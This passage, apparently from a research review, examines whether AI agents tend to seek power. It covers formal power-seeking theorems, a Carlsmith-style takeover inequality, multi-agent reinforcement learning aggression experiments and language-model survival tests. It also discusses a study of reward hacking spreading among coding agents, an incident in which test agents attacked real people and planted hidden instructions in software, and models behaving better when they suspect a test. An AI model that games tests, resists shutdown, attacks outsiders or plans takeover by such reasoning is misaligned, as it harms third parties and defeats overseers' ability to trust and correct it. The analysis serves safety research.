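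The theorem does not depend on uniform rewards. The rewards 10, 4, 2 and 0, for example, can be assigned to the four states in 24 orders. The 10 falls on shutdown in 6 of them and on another state in 18, so staying on is optimal three times as often as shutting down. This kind of majority is what Turner and colleagues mean by "most reward functions". They compare it to a vote among all the rearrangements of a reward function, and they prove that shutdown cannot win the vote whichever function one starts with.

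The proof relies on symmetry. Whenever shutdown is the best state, swapping its reward with that of another state produces a reward function for which staying on is better. Different functions produce different swapped versions, so at least as many functions must favour staying on as favour shutdown. The same reasoning works whenever the outcomes of one choice include a relabelled copy of the outcomes of the other. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost is stuck at "game over", while one who dodges it can still reach thousands of other end states. Most reward functions therefore favour dodging, even though few of them resemble the game's score.

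The choice that gives an agent more power is not always better for most goals. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one road leads to three end states and a more direct road leads to only two of them. The longer road gives the agent more power, 3/4 against 2/3. But two times in three, the direct road also leads to the agent's favourite end state, so the longer road is optimal only a third of the time.

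We also can't infer the probability that a real agent will behave in a certain way from a result that holds for most rearrangements of a reward function. Turner and colleagues note that some rearrangements are likelier than others, because designers try to specify good reward functions. They add that their results cover only optimal policies in finite environments, and that trained agents are rarely optimal.

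### When staying on can fail

In the example so far, an agent that tries to stay on always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability p and gets nothing if it fails. Let M be the best of the three rewards and S the reward for shutdown. The agent should try to stay on when

pM > S.

S is uniform between 0 and 1, so the chance that it falls below pM is pM. The average of M is 3/4, so the attempt is worthwhile with probability 3p/4, which is below one half when p is less than 2/3. With n end states instead of three, the probability is np/(n + 1).

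| Chance of success | Attempt is best, 3 end states | Attempt is best, 99 end states |
|---|---:|---:|
| Certain | 75.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.9 | 67.5% | 89.1% |
| 2/3 | 50.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 49.5% |

Each extra option raises the figure by less than the one before, and the figure never exceeds p. If these agents have only a 40% chance of reaching a future with a million possibilities, trying for it is still a poor bet for most of them.

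Impatience has the same effect as risk. If shutdown gives its reward immediately and the other end states are four steps further away, an agent with γ = 0.9 multiplies their value by 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Staying on is then optimal slightly less than half the time, even though it never fails.

### From optimal policies to trained agents

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace optimality with a weaker condition. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. Their example is a simplified Pac-Man in which the agent can reach a ghost, a cherry or an apple. If the settings value the ghost at 10, the cherry at 5 and the apple at 0, an agent that maximises value runs into the ghost and dies. If the ghost's value is swapped with that of either fruit, the agent survives.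 Every setting that leads to death thus has two counterparts that lead to survival. With n such swaps, the settings that lead to survival outnumber those that lead to death by at least n to one.

An agent can meet the condition without maximising anything. One that picks an outcome at random meets it, because it survives two times in three under every setting. An agent whose setting is a number from 1 to 6 also meets it if the agent dies only on a 1. An agent that always runs into the ghost fails the condition, because no setting makes it avoid the ghost.

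Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to training with Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player collects keys and swords in a temple full of rooms. DQN, an early training method, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so rewards elsewhere cannot affect what it learns and the theorem does not apply. A method that explores several rooms can learn to fetch the sword instead of the key if someone swaps their rewards. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and so will more often produce agents that seek power. It is plausible that better methods will be more retargetable, since a method that can teach only one behaviour is not much use. The claim that they will more often produce power-seeking agents needs more support, because developers don't choose settings at random. Even if most settings lead to power-seeking, developers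 may choose ones that don't.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore ask which goals are left once training has ruled some out. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both compatible goals. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

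Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down. Training gave no information about the rewards of states the agent never visited, so rearranging those rewards produces another goal that fits the training equally well. In their model, the agent receives the shutdown state's reward only once, but it receives the reward of a state it can return to on every visit. If γ is high enough, swapping the two rewards turns a goal that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on. With n such returnable states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

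Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions:

1. The agent learns a goal during training.
2. That goal is a random draw from the compatible set, with every member equally likely.
3. There are finitely many states and actions.
4. No reward is negative.
5. The agent gives later rewards enough weight (a high γ).
6. The agent cannot get from the new situation back to any state it saw in training.

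The fourth assumption matters more than it may seem to, because an agent that loses a little reward for every step it runs may do best to shut down as soon as its work is finished. The second is the hardest to believe. In CoinRun, the goals compatible with training include reaching some arbitrary screen the agent never saw, but the agent learned to go where the reward had always been. If training usually works like this, as the account of reinforced preferences suggests, then whether some form of power regularly accompanied reward matters more than how many goals are compatible with training.

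### Drawing goals at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to address the question. He imagines a perfectly rational superintelligence named Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what she would choose. Like Thorstad, he does not infer that an agent will pursue whatever would help it, but he emphasises drawbacks and the chance of success rather than scruples. A billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he doesn't try to get it, because he would rather spend the time on other things and would probably fail. Some people reply that a superintelligence could gain power with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so they are assuming something about Sia's desires.

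He finds that if Sia's desires are random, she is more likely to make choices that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, or give her more choices later. He finds no similar bias towards survival, better reasoning or resources as such. For example, if Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources would just slow her down.

This conflicts with Turner's theorem less than it seems to. In the four-state example, staying on is the better choice for most goals because it leads to three end states. If it led to only one, the agent would be as likely to prefer shutdown as survival, and surviving would gain it nothing by Turner's measure or by Gallow's. The remaining dispute is about how often survival and resources bring more choices in practice. Gallow may be too cautious about this, since people value money and computing power largely because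 these can be turned into many other things.

The bias towards certainty and the bias towards later choices can also favour different actions, as when an agent has to gamble to gain more options. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision. In the simple four-state example, the agent favours the options more often than not if p is above 2/3. Gallow also said that if critics object to anything, it should be the way he spreads probability over desires.

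Tarsney describes an agent's position by the set of probabilities it could give to different outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. But most real choices involve trade-offs, and he proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one such an agent is more likely to choose.

His proof uses a case with four outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves each of the others with a probability of 1/3. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves each of the others with 1/6. An agent that is happy with any outcome but one should prefer the first position, because it can rule out the bad outcome and be certain of a good one, while the second gives it only a 5/6 chance. An agent that cares about only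 one outcome should prefer the second position, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. So no ranking of the two positions by power would predict both choices.

The same difference affects how agents respond to risk. Suppose one of the four end states is worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. In three of four cases, the agent can reach the valuable state only by staying on, and it will try at any odds above zero because shutdown is worth nothing. The share of cases in which it tries to stay on therefore remains 75% however small p is, whereas with uniform rewards it fell to half at p = 2/3. To predict risky power-seeking, we therefore need some idea of how hard trained agents are to satisfy.

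The usefulness of power predicts agents' behavior more reliably when near-absolute power is available. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, so no position can be better for any goal. He shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, unless an agent already expects to do very well without it or would have to give up a lot to get it. If future agents live among many rivals, where none can hope for such power and seeking it is dangerous, its usefulness may predict little about what they do. Tarsney leaves open the case that probably matters most for early agents, in which an agent has a limited chance of success and would be much worse off if it failed.

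### What the counts leave out

Thorstad objects to counting rearrangements. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might count sheep. In the four-state example, replacing shutdown with nine such states would make twelve end states, and the agent would choose Dreamland under three-quarters of the rearrangements. If Turner's argument shows that agents avoid shutdown, it seems also to show that developers could make them safe by adding enough harmless states. A defender can reply that a clever agent would see all those states as much the same. Thorstad finds this reasonable but says that it gives up the counting on which the theorem depends.

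He is right that the numbers depend on how a modeller divides up the outcomes, so 3/4 in an invented example is not evidence about real machines. The direction of the result is harder to dismiss, because an agent free to act in the world can affect almost anything a goal might concern, and can still count sheep if its goal requires that. Dreamland has many states but offers little that would matter for most goals.

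Thorstad's other objection is stronger. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those values would describe a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder as options would multiply the possible swaps without making him more likely to commit a crime. An agent with a decent capacity for moral learning and reasonable training data might be just as unlikely to end up with rearranged values. Counting goals therefore helps predict an agent's behavior only with a further assumption, like Krakovna and Kramar's that goals are drawn at random. How reassuring this is depends on whether training gives agents firm scruples that extend to situations unlike any in training.

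Even a good forecast that agents will avoid shutdown would not show that they will cause the catastrophe people fear. Thorstad separates three claims: that power would be useful to agents, that they will pursue it, and a third, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, about how far they will go. Turner's theorem supports the first claim and, with added assumptions about training, goes some way towards supporting the second. It doesn't support the third, because counting reward functions doesn't measure how far agents will go. Tarsney adds that power need not come at anyone's expense. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would happily accept any topping the others suggested, every one of them has absolute power over the pizza.

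### How the odds change the choice

Joe Carlsmith has since offered a framework for predicting when an AI would try to take over. The agent must be able to plan, and it must care about what happens in the world over a long enough period. An agent that has to fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that would take a year. Whether an agent that meets these conditions attempts a takeover depends on its chance of success, how good success would be, how bad failure would be, how strongly it objects to what it would have to do along the way, and how well it could do by peaceful means.

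One can write these as a rough inequality. Let W be the value of success, F the value of failure, K the agent's distaste for the means, and B the value of its best peaceful alternative. It should make the attempt when pW + (1 − p)F − K > B, or

p > (B + K − F)/(W − F).

If an agent values taking power at 1, failing in the attempt at 0 and behaving well at 0.9, and has no distaste for lying or sabotage, it needs a better than 90% chance of success for the attempt to be worthwhile. If failure is worth −1, perhaps because developers would retrain the agent to oppose its present goal, it needs a better than 95% chance. If failure is worth 0 but the agent's distaste for lying and sabotage subtracts 0.2, the attempt is never worthwhile, because the chance of success would have to exceed 110%.

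On Carlsmith's account, this calculation hardly matters if an AI could take over easily and by many routes, as the classic arguments assume. Then p is close to 1, and K is close to 0 because the agent can probably find a route that avoids whatever it objects to. Even a slight preference for success over the peaceful alternative would be enough to justify an attempt. Bostrom's example of an AI that takes over the world to make sure it has produced one paperclip makes sense only on this assumption. If p were 0.7, the same AI should probably recount its paperclip and stop there rather than attempt a takeover.

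In Carlsmith's framework, developers can influence every term on the right-hand side. They may not be able to give an agent exactly the values they want, but a moderate dislike of deception and a good peaceful alternative could still deter an agent that is unsure of winning. Both matter less as p approaches 1.

The earlier calculation for chimpanzee raids is a special case of this inequality. If the attackers gain nothing by refraining (B = 0), have no scruples (K = 0), gain V from a kill and lose C if they fail, the inequality becomes p > C/(V + C). Male chimpanzees and a calculating machine could therefore respond to odds in much the same way, but we can't learn from chimpanzees what a machine would value in place of a kill.

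### Varying the goal and varying the environment

Turner and colleagues mention biology only once, when they list convergent evolution, with flight as the example, among earlier studies of convergence. The comparison is looser than it looks because their theorems fix the environment and vary the goal. Lions, ants and chimpanzees live in very different environments, but selection in all three favored traits that increased the number of descendants. Comparing them therefore shows in which environments coalitionary killing serves that one goal.

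Gallow explains that he varies Sia's desires because he knows a natural way to assign probabilities to them, but not to the decisions she might face. Biologists can compare many environments, but they cannot find a wild species that evolved to pursue an arbitrary goal, such as calculating digits of pi.

Comparisons of species cover roughly one goal across many environments, while a theorem about a particular environment covers many goals in that environment. With ten goals and ten environments, the two together would cover 19 of the 100 combinations, whereas Bostrom's thesis is about a wide range of goals and environments. We could infer the other combinations if the effects of goals and environments on the usefulness of power were separate and additive, but they aren't. Guarding a fruit grove, for example, serves only some goals, and only where the fruit is rich.

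One objection with some force is that animals' immediate goals do differ. No chimpanzee is trying to maximise its descendants. A male may want rank or a mate, a mother needs food for her infant, and a lion wants meat. If fighting for territory helps with all of these, comparing species does involve different goals. At Ngogo, for example, the males did most of the killing, and the females, who presumably wanted different things, had more surviving young on the larger territory.

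But selection had already filtered these goals. An immediate goal could become common in a species only if animals that pursued it tended to leave descendants in their environment, so the sample leaves out all the goals for which territory and survival are useless. The sample is therefore little evidence about the arbitrary goals that Bostrom and Gallow have in mind. The goals also change with the environment. Lions want meat and live where there are herds to defend, so comparing lions with chimpanzees cannot separate the effect of wanting meat from the effect of living among prey.

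Worker ants that die in battle for their colonies show that even survival depends on what selection favors. Survival comes first on Bostrom's list of useful means, yet millions of animals give it up when doing so helps their colony. This fits his thesis, which treats survival as a means, and counts against the idea that anything shaped by competition must always try to stay alive.

Domestic animals come closer to a test of different goals, because breeders have selected closely related animals by their own standards. People have the widest range of goals of any species, though they share many evolved motives. Trained agents allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can train copies of one network on different rewards in the same environment, or on the same reward in different environments.

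Turner's theorems also leave out opponents, the part of the environment that matters most in the ape studies. Whether a chimpanzee attacks depends largely on how many opponents are present. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet understand when policies that seek power would take it from other agents.

### Safe raids and near-absolute power

Chimpanzees attack when they can do so at little risk, and Tarsney's predictions are firmest when agents can gain near-absolute power. These are different conditions, though both could be called overwhelming superiority. A raid is safe when the probability of success, p, is high and failure would do the attackers little harm, whereas power is near-absolute when success would let the agent bring about almost anything it might want.

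Near-certain success and a large gain in power can occur separately. Eight male chimpanzees who catch a lone stranger are almost certain to win, and they attack because the risk is tiny, even though winning only slightly weakens a neighbour and lets them do little that they couldn't do before. A general may attempt a coup despite an even chance of being shot, because he could gain control of a whole country. Only an agent that could seize near-absolute power with near-certainty would meet both conditions, and the classic arguments are about such an agent.

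Safe raids can add up to something larger. The Ngogo chimpanzees, for example, enlarged their territory after killing 21 neighbours. Carlsmith likewise notes that an AI might begin by seeking only a little more freedom or computing power, with no plan to take over. But small risks add up as well. If each of 21 steps succeeds 98% of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is

0.98²¹ ≈ 0.65,

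which is just below the two-thirds at which most agents in the four-state example would rather shut down. An agent that gained nothing until the last step, and lost everything if any step failed, might therefore never begin. An agent that profited from every step could ignore the total and consider only the next one.

Safe raids are probably the more relevant condition for agents that are still far weaker than humanity as a whole. An agent that can quietly take more server time than its task requires is roughly in the position of the eight males, if nobody is likely to notice and the penalty is small. Whether it has any reason to take the time depends on its goal. More server time helps an agent that wants to test a thousand designs but not one that has finished its report. The goal matters less as the available power becomes more nearly absolute, because almost any goal would benefit. When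 the gains are small, the goal matters a great deal, so we can't predict that an agent will take an opportunity just because it is safe.

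## What experiments on trained agents show when conditions are varied

With trained agents, researchers can test more directly than with chimpanzees whether an agent attacks whenever it is safe to or only when it also gains something. They can set what earns reward, change the food supply or the rivals, and count the attacks. The first such experiments used small networks that learned by trial and error in simple games. Recent ones use language models, whose behaviour is harder to interpret because they have already learned from a great deal of text about hunger, war and AI.

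### Scarce apples and a beam

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes a game called Gathering, in which two agents move around a grid and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. Each agent can also fire a beam that removes its rival from the game for a set time after two hits. Hitting a rival earns no reward directly, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself for a while.

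The team varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a tagged rival stayed away, but kept the reward and the learning method the same. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired much more often where apples were scarce than where they were plentiful. They also fired more often where a tagged rival was gone for longer.

Lengthening the rival's absence raises both V, the value of winning, and C, the cost of losing, because the attacker benefits while the rival is gone. Leibo and colleagues call the length of the absence the "conflict-cost", which makes their result look like the opposite of the Hawk–Dove game, in which animals fight less when fighting is more dangerous.

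A rough calculation shows why scarcity mattered. Suppose an agent can pick at most 10 apples in 100 steps. If 30 grow in that time, both agents pick 10, and neither gains by removing the other. If only 10 grow, they get 5 each, and an agent that removes its rival for 100 steps gets 5 more. If aiming takes 20 steps, the attacker loses one apple, so the attack is well worth making. If the rival came back after 10 steps, the attacker would gain only half an apple, which is less than it lost by aiming.

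With only 2 apples growing in 100 steps, the attacker would gain 1 and give up 0.2, the same ratio as before. The calculation depends on whether one agent's picking leaves less for the other. Agents in Gathering can't starve, and each apple earns them the same reward however few there are. The experiment is therefore evidence about competition and not about need. Field studies can rarely separate the two.

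The team also varied the agents themselves. Agents that gave more weight to later rewards were more aggressive, because an attack brings a benefit only after the rival has gone. This supports the earlier point that a patient agent may find it worthwhile to eliminate a rival that an impatient agent would avoid. Agents with larger networks were also more aggressive, apparently because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples.

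Larger networks had the opposite effect in the team's other game, Wolfpack. Two wolves chase a prey animal, and when one touches it, each wolf within a certain distance earns a reward. The reward is larger if both wolves are that close. Agents hunted together more when this bonus or the distance was larger. Some pairs learned to meet first and then hunt, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner. Cooperating was harder to learn than hunting alone, and larger networks cooperated more. So Zador and LeCun are right that greater ability does not by itself lead to domination, but it does make attacks more likely where attacking is both profitable and hard to learn.

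Role-play and awareness of being tested cannot explain these results, because the networks had only two small hidden layers and had never processed any text. A better objection is that the designers gave the agents both a weapon and a reason to use it. The experiment shows that agents can learn by trial and error to attack when attacking benefits them, but not how often it would benefit them in the real world.

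### A shortage the agents caused

In Gathering, the experimenters set how scarce the apples were. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), the agents could cause the shortage. Up to 12 agents shared an orchard where apples grew back faster when more apples remained nearby. If the agents picked a patch bare, it stayed bare until the game restarted. Each agent could also use a beam to remove another from the game for 25 steps.

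Over training, the agents went through three phases. For about the first 900 games they wandered around, found plenty of apples and learned that the beam was no use. Then they became so good at picking that they stripped the orchard by about halfway through each game. At the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random. From about game 1,500, agents began to tag one another when apples were very scarce, and with further training they did so when apples were more and more plentiful. The total harvest recovered and slightly exceeded its early level, because some agents were always out of the game and the apples had time to grow back.

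Tagging spread from scarcity to abundance. This looks like a habit that outlived its purpose, as with the agent that went on collecting keys, but tagging in a full orchard may also have increased an agent's reward by stopping rivals from emptying the orchard later. Late in training, an agent that tagged could expect more reward than one that didn't, however many of the others tagged, although the group as a whole did best when seven agents refrained. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers would have to move the trained agents to an orchard that nobody could exhaust and see whether they kept tagging.

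Perolat and colleagues also varied relative strength by giving the beam to only one of the 12 agents. That agent took over a small territory, kept the others out and collected more apples than they did. It also left enough apples for its patch to recover, while the other 11 stripped the rest of the map. Its position was a little like that of eight male chimpanzees facing a stranger, since it risked only some time by attacking.

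Another experiment gave every agent a beam and varied how easy it was to defend an area. Three maps had apples in the same places and differed only in their walls. When each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the rewards for a long time. The first agent to learn had no such advantage when there were more entrances or no walls. On a fourth map, one walled region was richer than the rest, and the other agents never caught up with the early winner.

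This is close to the biologists' explanation of why chimpanzees fight over a rich grove but not over thinly scattered fruit, and it fits Fry and Söderberg's argument that mobile foragers had little reason to fight over land too large to defend. Apples were equally abundant on the three matched maps, so the walls alone caused the difference. Human and animal data rarely let researchers isolate a single factor this way.

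### Ranks that nobody designed

In Gathering and the orchard, agents attack for food. Dominance is a more lasting relation, in which one animal regularly gives way to another. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested whether dominance could arise among agents not built to seek rank.

Researchers trained 300 groups of six agents. In each round, the agents met in random pairs, and each chose hawk or dove knowing only its opponent's number. A hawk that met a dove earned 5 points, while the dove lost 2. Two doves earned nothing, and two hawks lost 10 points each.

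If the agents could not tell one another apart, hawks and doves would do equally well when the share of hawks, h, satisfied

−10h + 5(1 − h) = −2h,

which gives h = 5/13, or about 0.38. Each agent would then lose about 0.77 a round on average. If one member of each pair always plays hawk and the other always gives way, they get 5 and −2, an average gain of 1.5. The subordinate does badly out of this, but fighting back would cost it 10 instead of 2.

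The agents did learn to settle matters this way. Each group developed a stable pecking order, and the 300 groups produced 248 different ones, most of which appeared only once. All the agents used the same learning method and the same rewards, so chance early in training probably decided which agents ranked highest. When Rachum and colleagues added noise to the opponents' numbers, the ranks became weaker, so the order depended on the agents' ability to recognise one another.

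An agent at the top of one group might therefore have ended up at the bottom of another. Zador and LeCun attribute dominance in animals to a drive that natural selection gave them, but these agents formed stable ranks with a reward for winning each contest and none for rank itself. The experiment shows how a motive to win can produce a hierarchy, but not where that motive would come from in a machine trained for other tasks.

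The ranks could also persist after most of the group was replaced. Rachum and colleagues put two trained agents in a group with four untrained ones and gave each newcomer the number of an agent the veterans had known. The veterans kept attacking some numbers and giving way to others. In the median case, 80% of the relationships that developed among the newcomers matched those in the old group, compared with about half expected by chance.

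Rachum and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Olof Leimar combined reinforcement learning with simulated evolution and also saw hierarchies form. They also compare their own agents with captive mice and find that ties are least common at the top and bottom of the hierarchy in both groups. That resemblance is weak evidence, because the team chose the speed of learning that made the agents look most like the mice.

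### Language models that can starve

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models into a world modelled on Sugarscape, a simulation from the 1990s in which simple agents compete for food. Agents lose energy with every step, gain it from sources on a grid, and die when it runs out. They can share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The instructions described these rules but did not tell the models to survive.

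In one test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Some runs added a single sentence telling the model it was a player in a simulation game. In another test, an agent had to fetch treasure, either by a safe path or across poison that the instructions described as deadly.

| Model | Attacked, no mention of a game | Attacked, told it was a game | Obeyed, safe path | Obeyed, poisoned path |
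|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human text gives models a survival instinct, and that larger models are more aggressive. Their figures do not support the second claim well. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which they count among the larger models, never attacked and always crossed the poison. Five of the eight models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83% of trials.

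The paper also does less to test scarcity than its abstract suggests. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes attacked in a larger simulation that had food, but that simulation also had many more agents and ran for much longer. Isolating scarcity would have required rerunning the two-agent test with food on the grid and everything else unchanged. Both agents in that test also had the same energy and the same power to kill, so relative strength did not vary.

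The percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. If the sentence had no effect, six attacks in twelve trials would still split at least this unevenly about 8% of the time. The effect may well be real, but the sample is too small to establish it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the paper's text and table also disagree about the direction of the change.

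GPT-4o became calmer when it thought it was only playing, which Masumori and Ikegami take as a sign that its aggression was genuine. But it could equally have been playing a different character in each case. At every step, the instructions asked the model to describe its "thoughts and feelings" and listed its age, parent and descendants. A model trained on stories of castaways and famines could imitate them here. One agent sent its victim a message that ended "No hard feelings", which reads like a line from a story. The team did test the wording of the action, and found similar behaviour when the instructions said "attack" instead of "attack and kill".

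The treasure test is better controlled because the task stayed the same and only the danger changed. Four models obeyed in a third of the poisoned trials, and three of those four had always obeyed when the path was safe. This could be self-preservation, but an agent that wanted only the treasure might also hesitate, because it couldn't reach the treasure if it died on the way. The instructions warned that an agent that stepped on the poison would "die soon", but didn't make clear whether it would live long enough to reach the treasure. A test could separate the two motives by guaranteeing that the agent would have time to finish the task before it died.

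### Cheating neighbours

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, which used more than 20,000 agents to study how this form of cheating spreads. Cheating gives an agent no extra resources or control over anyone, so the results are not about power-seeking. But they show how much a model's conduct can change while its instructions and parameters stay the same.

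Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The rules forbade writing code to satisfy particular tests. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the faulty test, or stop and report the fault. Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and only 7% of its agents cheated when they worked alone.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. In each network he planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. In the first round after the planted cheat, 11% of the other agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour the figure was 44%, compared with 2% among the rest.

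That gap may exaggerate the neighbours' effect. Apart from the planted agents, nobody chose which neighbours would cheat. If some problems were easier to cheat on, agents working on them would have had more cheating neighbours and also cheated more themselves. Vaid's smaller experiments avoid this because he chose what each agent saw. When the shared record contained one cheat marked as accepted, cheating rose from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1.

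Even with no cheat to copy, Luna cheated far more often in a team than alone, apparently because one sentence in the team instructions said the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents that had an empty record and weren't given the sentence, 4 of 68 did.

Vaid came closest to varying the penalty for misconduct in an experiment that added a line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat. Copying fell from 96% to 68%. The line changed both the apparent approval and the penalty, so we can't tell which mattered. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that a teammate's cheat works partly as permission and partly as a demonstration of how to cheat, and these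 results fit both.

The change did not last long. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% against 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. The cheating therefore seems to have been more a response to what the agents could see at the time than a lasting preference.

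Claude Opus 5.5 responded differently. It saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test in all of them. Vaid adds that another team found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so a ranking of models from one experiment may not hold in the next. In his own experiments, conditions changed some models' behaviour drastically and left another's unchanged. This matters for the whole dispute because neither the conditions nor the model alone would have been enough to predict the outcome.

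Role-play is a less plausible explanation here than in the Sugarscape study, because the agents were writing real code and had no story to act out. They might have suspected a test because the problem had an impossible requirement, and Vaid does not report checking for this. But the requirement was the same in every condition, so suspicion could explain the differences between conditions only if the record of a teammate's cheat changed how suspicious the agents were.

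### The July incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered the problem of what a model believes about its situation when one of its tests went wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that it tests models with open internet access and some safety filters turned off to find out what they can do. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine test of hacking skills. Some agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

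Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* names the two models. Most cases involved Claude Mythos 5. In one, the agent settled on the wrong target and tried to plant hidden instructions in a real software project, then used a second identity to make it look as if someone had reviewed the code. This is closer to power-seeking than Vaid's cheating, because the agent was trying to gain access to other people's systems. As far as anyone can tell, it sought that access to complete the exercise.

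The programmer Simon Willison found the behaviour entirely unsurprising, given that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the filters. The set-up was indeed far from ordinary use. But the disabled filters explain only why nothing stopped the attack, not why the agent deceived a stranger instead of reporting that it could not finish the task.

An obvious defense of the agent is that it thought the people were part of the exercise. AISI said at first that its evidence on this was mixed and that it could not be certain. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published on AISI's *Blog* in October, examines why Mythos 5 attempted the attack and draws wider lessons about model behavior and human oversight.

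A model may attack only because it believes that nobody real will suffer. Researchers could test this excuse by running the same scenario in two versions and telling the model in one of them that the target is a real person who has nothing to do with the exercise. If the model still attacked in that version, the excuse would be less convincing, though the model might not have believed the researchers.

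Anthropic searched its training but could not identify a single root cause of the biased reasoning that Mythos 5 had shown in another cybersecurity incident. It reports that such reasoning has become less common in its newer models and suggests that changes in training are responsible. It also admits that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

### Performing for the examiner

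A model that suspects an experiment is not real might behave worse because it thinks the story calls for a villain, which would make the experiment overstate the danger. It might also behave better because it thinks it is being graded, and the experiment would then understate the danger. Claude Sonnet 4 was more willing to sabotage research when the AI in the story had another name, which is evidence for the first effect. The second is harder to detect, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safe in tests.

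A little arithmetic shows how much difference this could make. Suppose a company's older and newer models have the same disposition: each attacks in 5% of the runs where it suspects a test and in 36% of the others. If the older model suspects a test in a fifth of its runs, it will attack in

0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 36% ≈ 30%

of them. If the newer one suspects a test in three-fifths of its runs, it will attack in about 17%. An observer would see attacks fall by almost half, though neither model would be any safer than the other outside a test. A real improvement would produce the same figures, so the observed rates alone can't distinguish the two. Researchers would need to compare runs in which the models seemed equally unsuspecting, and even then a model may not mention its suspicions.

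Keeping agents from learning about their situation is becoming difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent called OpenClaw had worked out from inside a closed test environment which organisation was running it. It also inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research, despite AISI's initial measures to prevent this.

A separate objection, which AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* acknowledges, is that experimenters find bad behaviour by deliberately searching for scenarios that produce it. Such a search can mislead even when a model's disposition never changes. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs whatever the scenario, and researchers run each of 1,000 scenarios 20 times. By chance alone, about 16 scenarios will show misbehaviour in at least a fifth of their runs. If researchers published only those 16 and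 explained what made them dangerous, they would be attributing chance results to features of the scenarios.

One remedy is to choose the conditions in advance and measure how much each one matters. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) do this for 12 features of a model's environment, six strategic and six not. They also take explicit steps to avoid circular analysis, of which the 16 scenarios would be an example. Separating the two kinds of feature helps distinguish motives, because an agent that calculates should respond to changes in what it could gain or lose, but not to changes that leave the stakes the same. A model that reacted just as strongly to a change of wording would look more like it was responding to cues or playing a part.

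Järviniemi and colleagues estimate the size of each effect with generalised linear models. In a common version, the logarithm of the odds of misbehaviour is a sum of contributions from each feature:

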